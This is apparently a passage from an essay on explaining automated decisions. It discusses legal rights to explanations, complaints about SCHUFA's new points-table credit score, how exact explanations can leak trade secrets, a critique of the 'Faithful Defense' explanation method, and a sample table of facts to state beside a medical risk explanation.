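American law also gives people a right to explanations. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* quotes Rohit Chopra, who headed the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as saying in 2022 that every refused credit applicant has a right to a specific explanation, however complex the algorithm. The paper concludes that explanations must be completely faithful to satisfy the law. That reading is reasonable, but it goes further than Chopra's quoted words.

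### A points table for a whole country

SCHUFA, a German credit agency with data on about 68 million people, introduced a new score in March 2026 that runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. According to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, consumers can calculate it themselves.

Consumers still complained, and *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes cases from its members' advice centres between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts could not accept a score of 695. Others could not find out why their rating had fallen when the new system replaced the old one. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

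Many of the complaints are about the criteria rather than the arithmetic. One person objected to losing points for switching to cheaper providers, and another to the criterion "age of the oldest credit card", which penalises people who never needed one. Both understood part of the model well enough to dispute it. A clear explanation can lead to more complaints, so a lender shouldn't treat them as a sign that the explanation has failed.

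The more serious problem is that a company may not have used the published table. SCHUFA reported in 2026 that about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one, and it expected about 50% by the end of the year. For customers of the other companies, the points can explain the new score exactly but not the decision the company made.

### Keeping the model secret

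SCHUFA chose to publish its criteria, but many lenders regard their models as trade secrets, and exact explanations gradually reveal them. A table with sixteen variables and three bands for each has 48 point values. Each fully itemised explanation reveals sixteen of them, so a competitor could learn them all from three well-chosen applications, though finding where each band begins would take more.

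In Europe, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice set this requirement, and in the same ruling it rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was involved.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* proposes a technical solution called Faithful Defense. It works on models made of if-then rules that refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. (Points tables with a few bands can be converted into this form.) Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Quoting the rule to a 19-year-old applicant would reveal the decision for every applicant with such an income. Faithful Defense instead gives the reason as "income below $5,000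 and age 20 or under". The model refuses everyone who fits that description, so the explanation is true of the model, but it reveals the decision for far fewer people.

The method keeps all the conditions of a rule that the applicant meets and adds others that are also true of the applicant. It chooses the additions, up to a set length, that leave the fewest training records matching the explanation. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the method reuses it, which reveals nothing new. An attacker can still test a rule's boundaries, for instance by applying with an income of $5,001, so the method aims to slow the copying. The paper reports that this worked against three attack strategies.

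The paper defends the added condition by pointing out that the lender could have split the rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. That is correct, but the condition can mislead the applicant. It is unnecessary, like the needless tests on a decision tree's path, except that here the lender adds it on purpose. A 19-year-old might reasonably decide to wait two years and apply again, and would get another refusal. The explanation also gives age as a reason when the model didn't need it. This seems unlikely to satisfy a court that wants people to know how different data would have changed the result. The method seems better suited to protecting a model from competitors than to advising an applicant.

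### What to state beside an explanation

Readers can't tell from a bar chart whether its numbers are exact, or what they are measured against. Whoever produces the chart should therefore add a few facts. Here is how they might look for the heart-attack patient, with invented figures:

| | Additive model, read directly | Black box, explained with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or estimated | Exact for this model | Estimated from 2,000 queries |
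| Scale | Log-odds; the risk is 33% with the age contribution and 18% without it | Log-odds, before conversion to a probability |
| Baseline | The training patients, over whom each curve averages zero | 500 patients treated in 2025 |
| Measured error | None in the sum except rounding; refitting on resampled records gave age +0.6 to +1.0 | Repeated runs gave age +0.65 to +0.75; the same settings had a typical error of 0.04 on an additive model |
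| What it does not show | Whether lowering blood pressure would lower this patient's risk | The same, and how the score would change if one measurement changed |

The two ranges for age aren't comparable, because the additive model's comes from refitting the model and SHAP's only from rerunning the explanation.

A patient doesn't need all of this on the first page. "Your estimated risk is 33%, and your age raised it most" may be enough, with the full statement available to the doctor or an auditor. The doctor also needs a warning when the patient is unlike most patients in the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that doctors should give their own estimate before seeing the model's.
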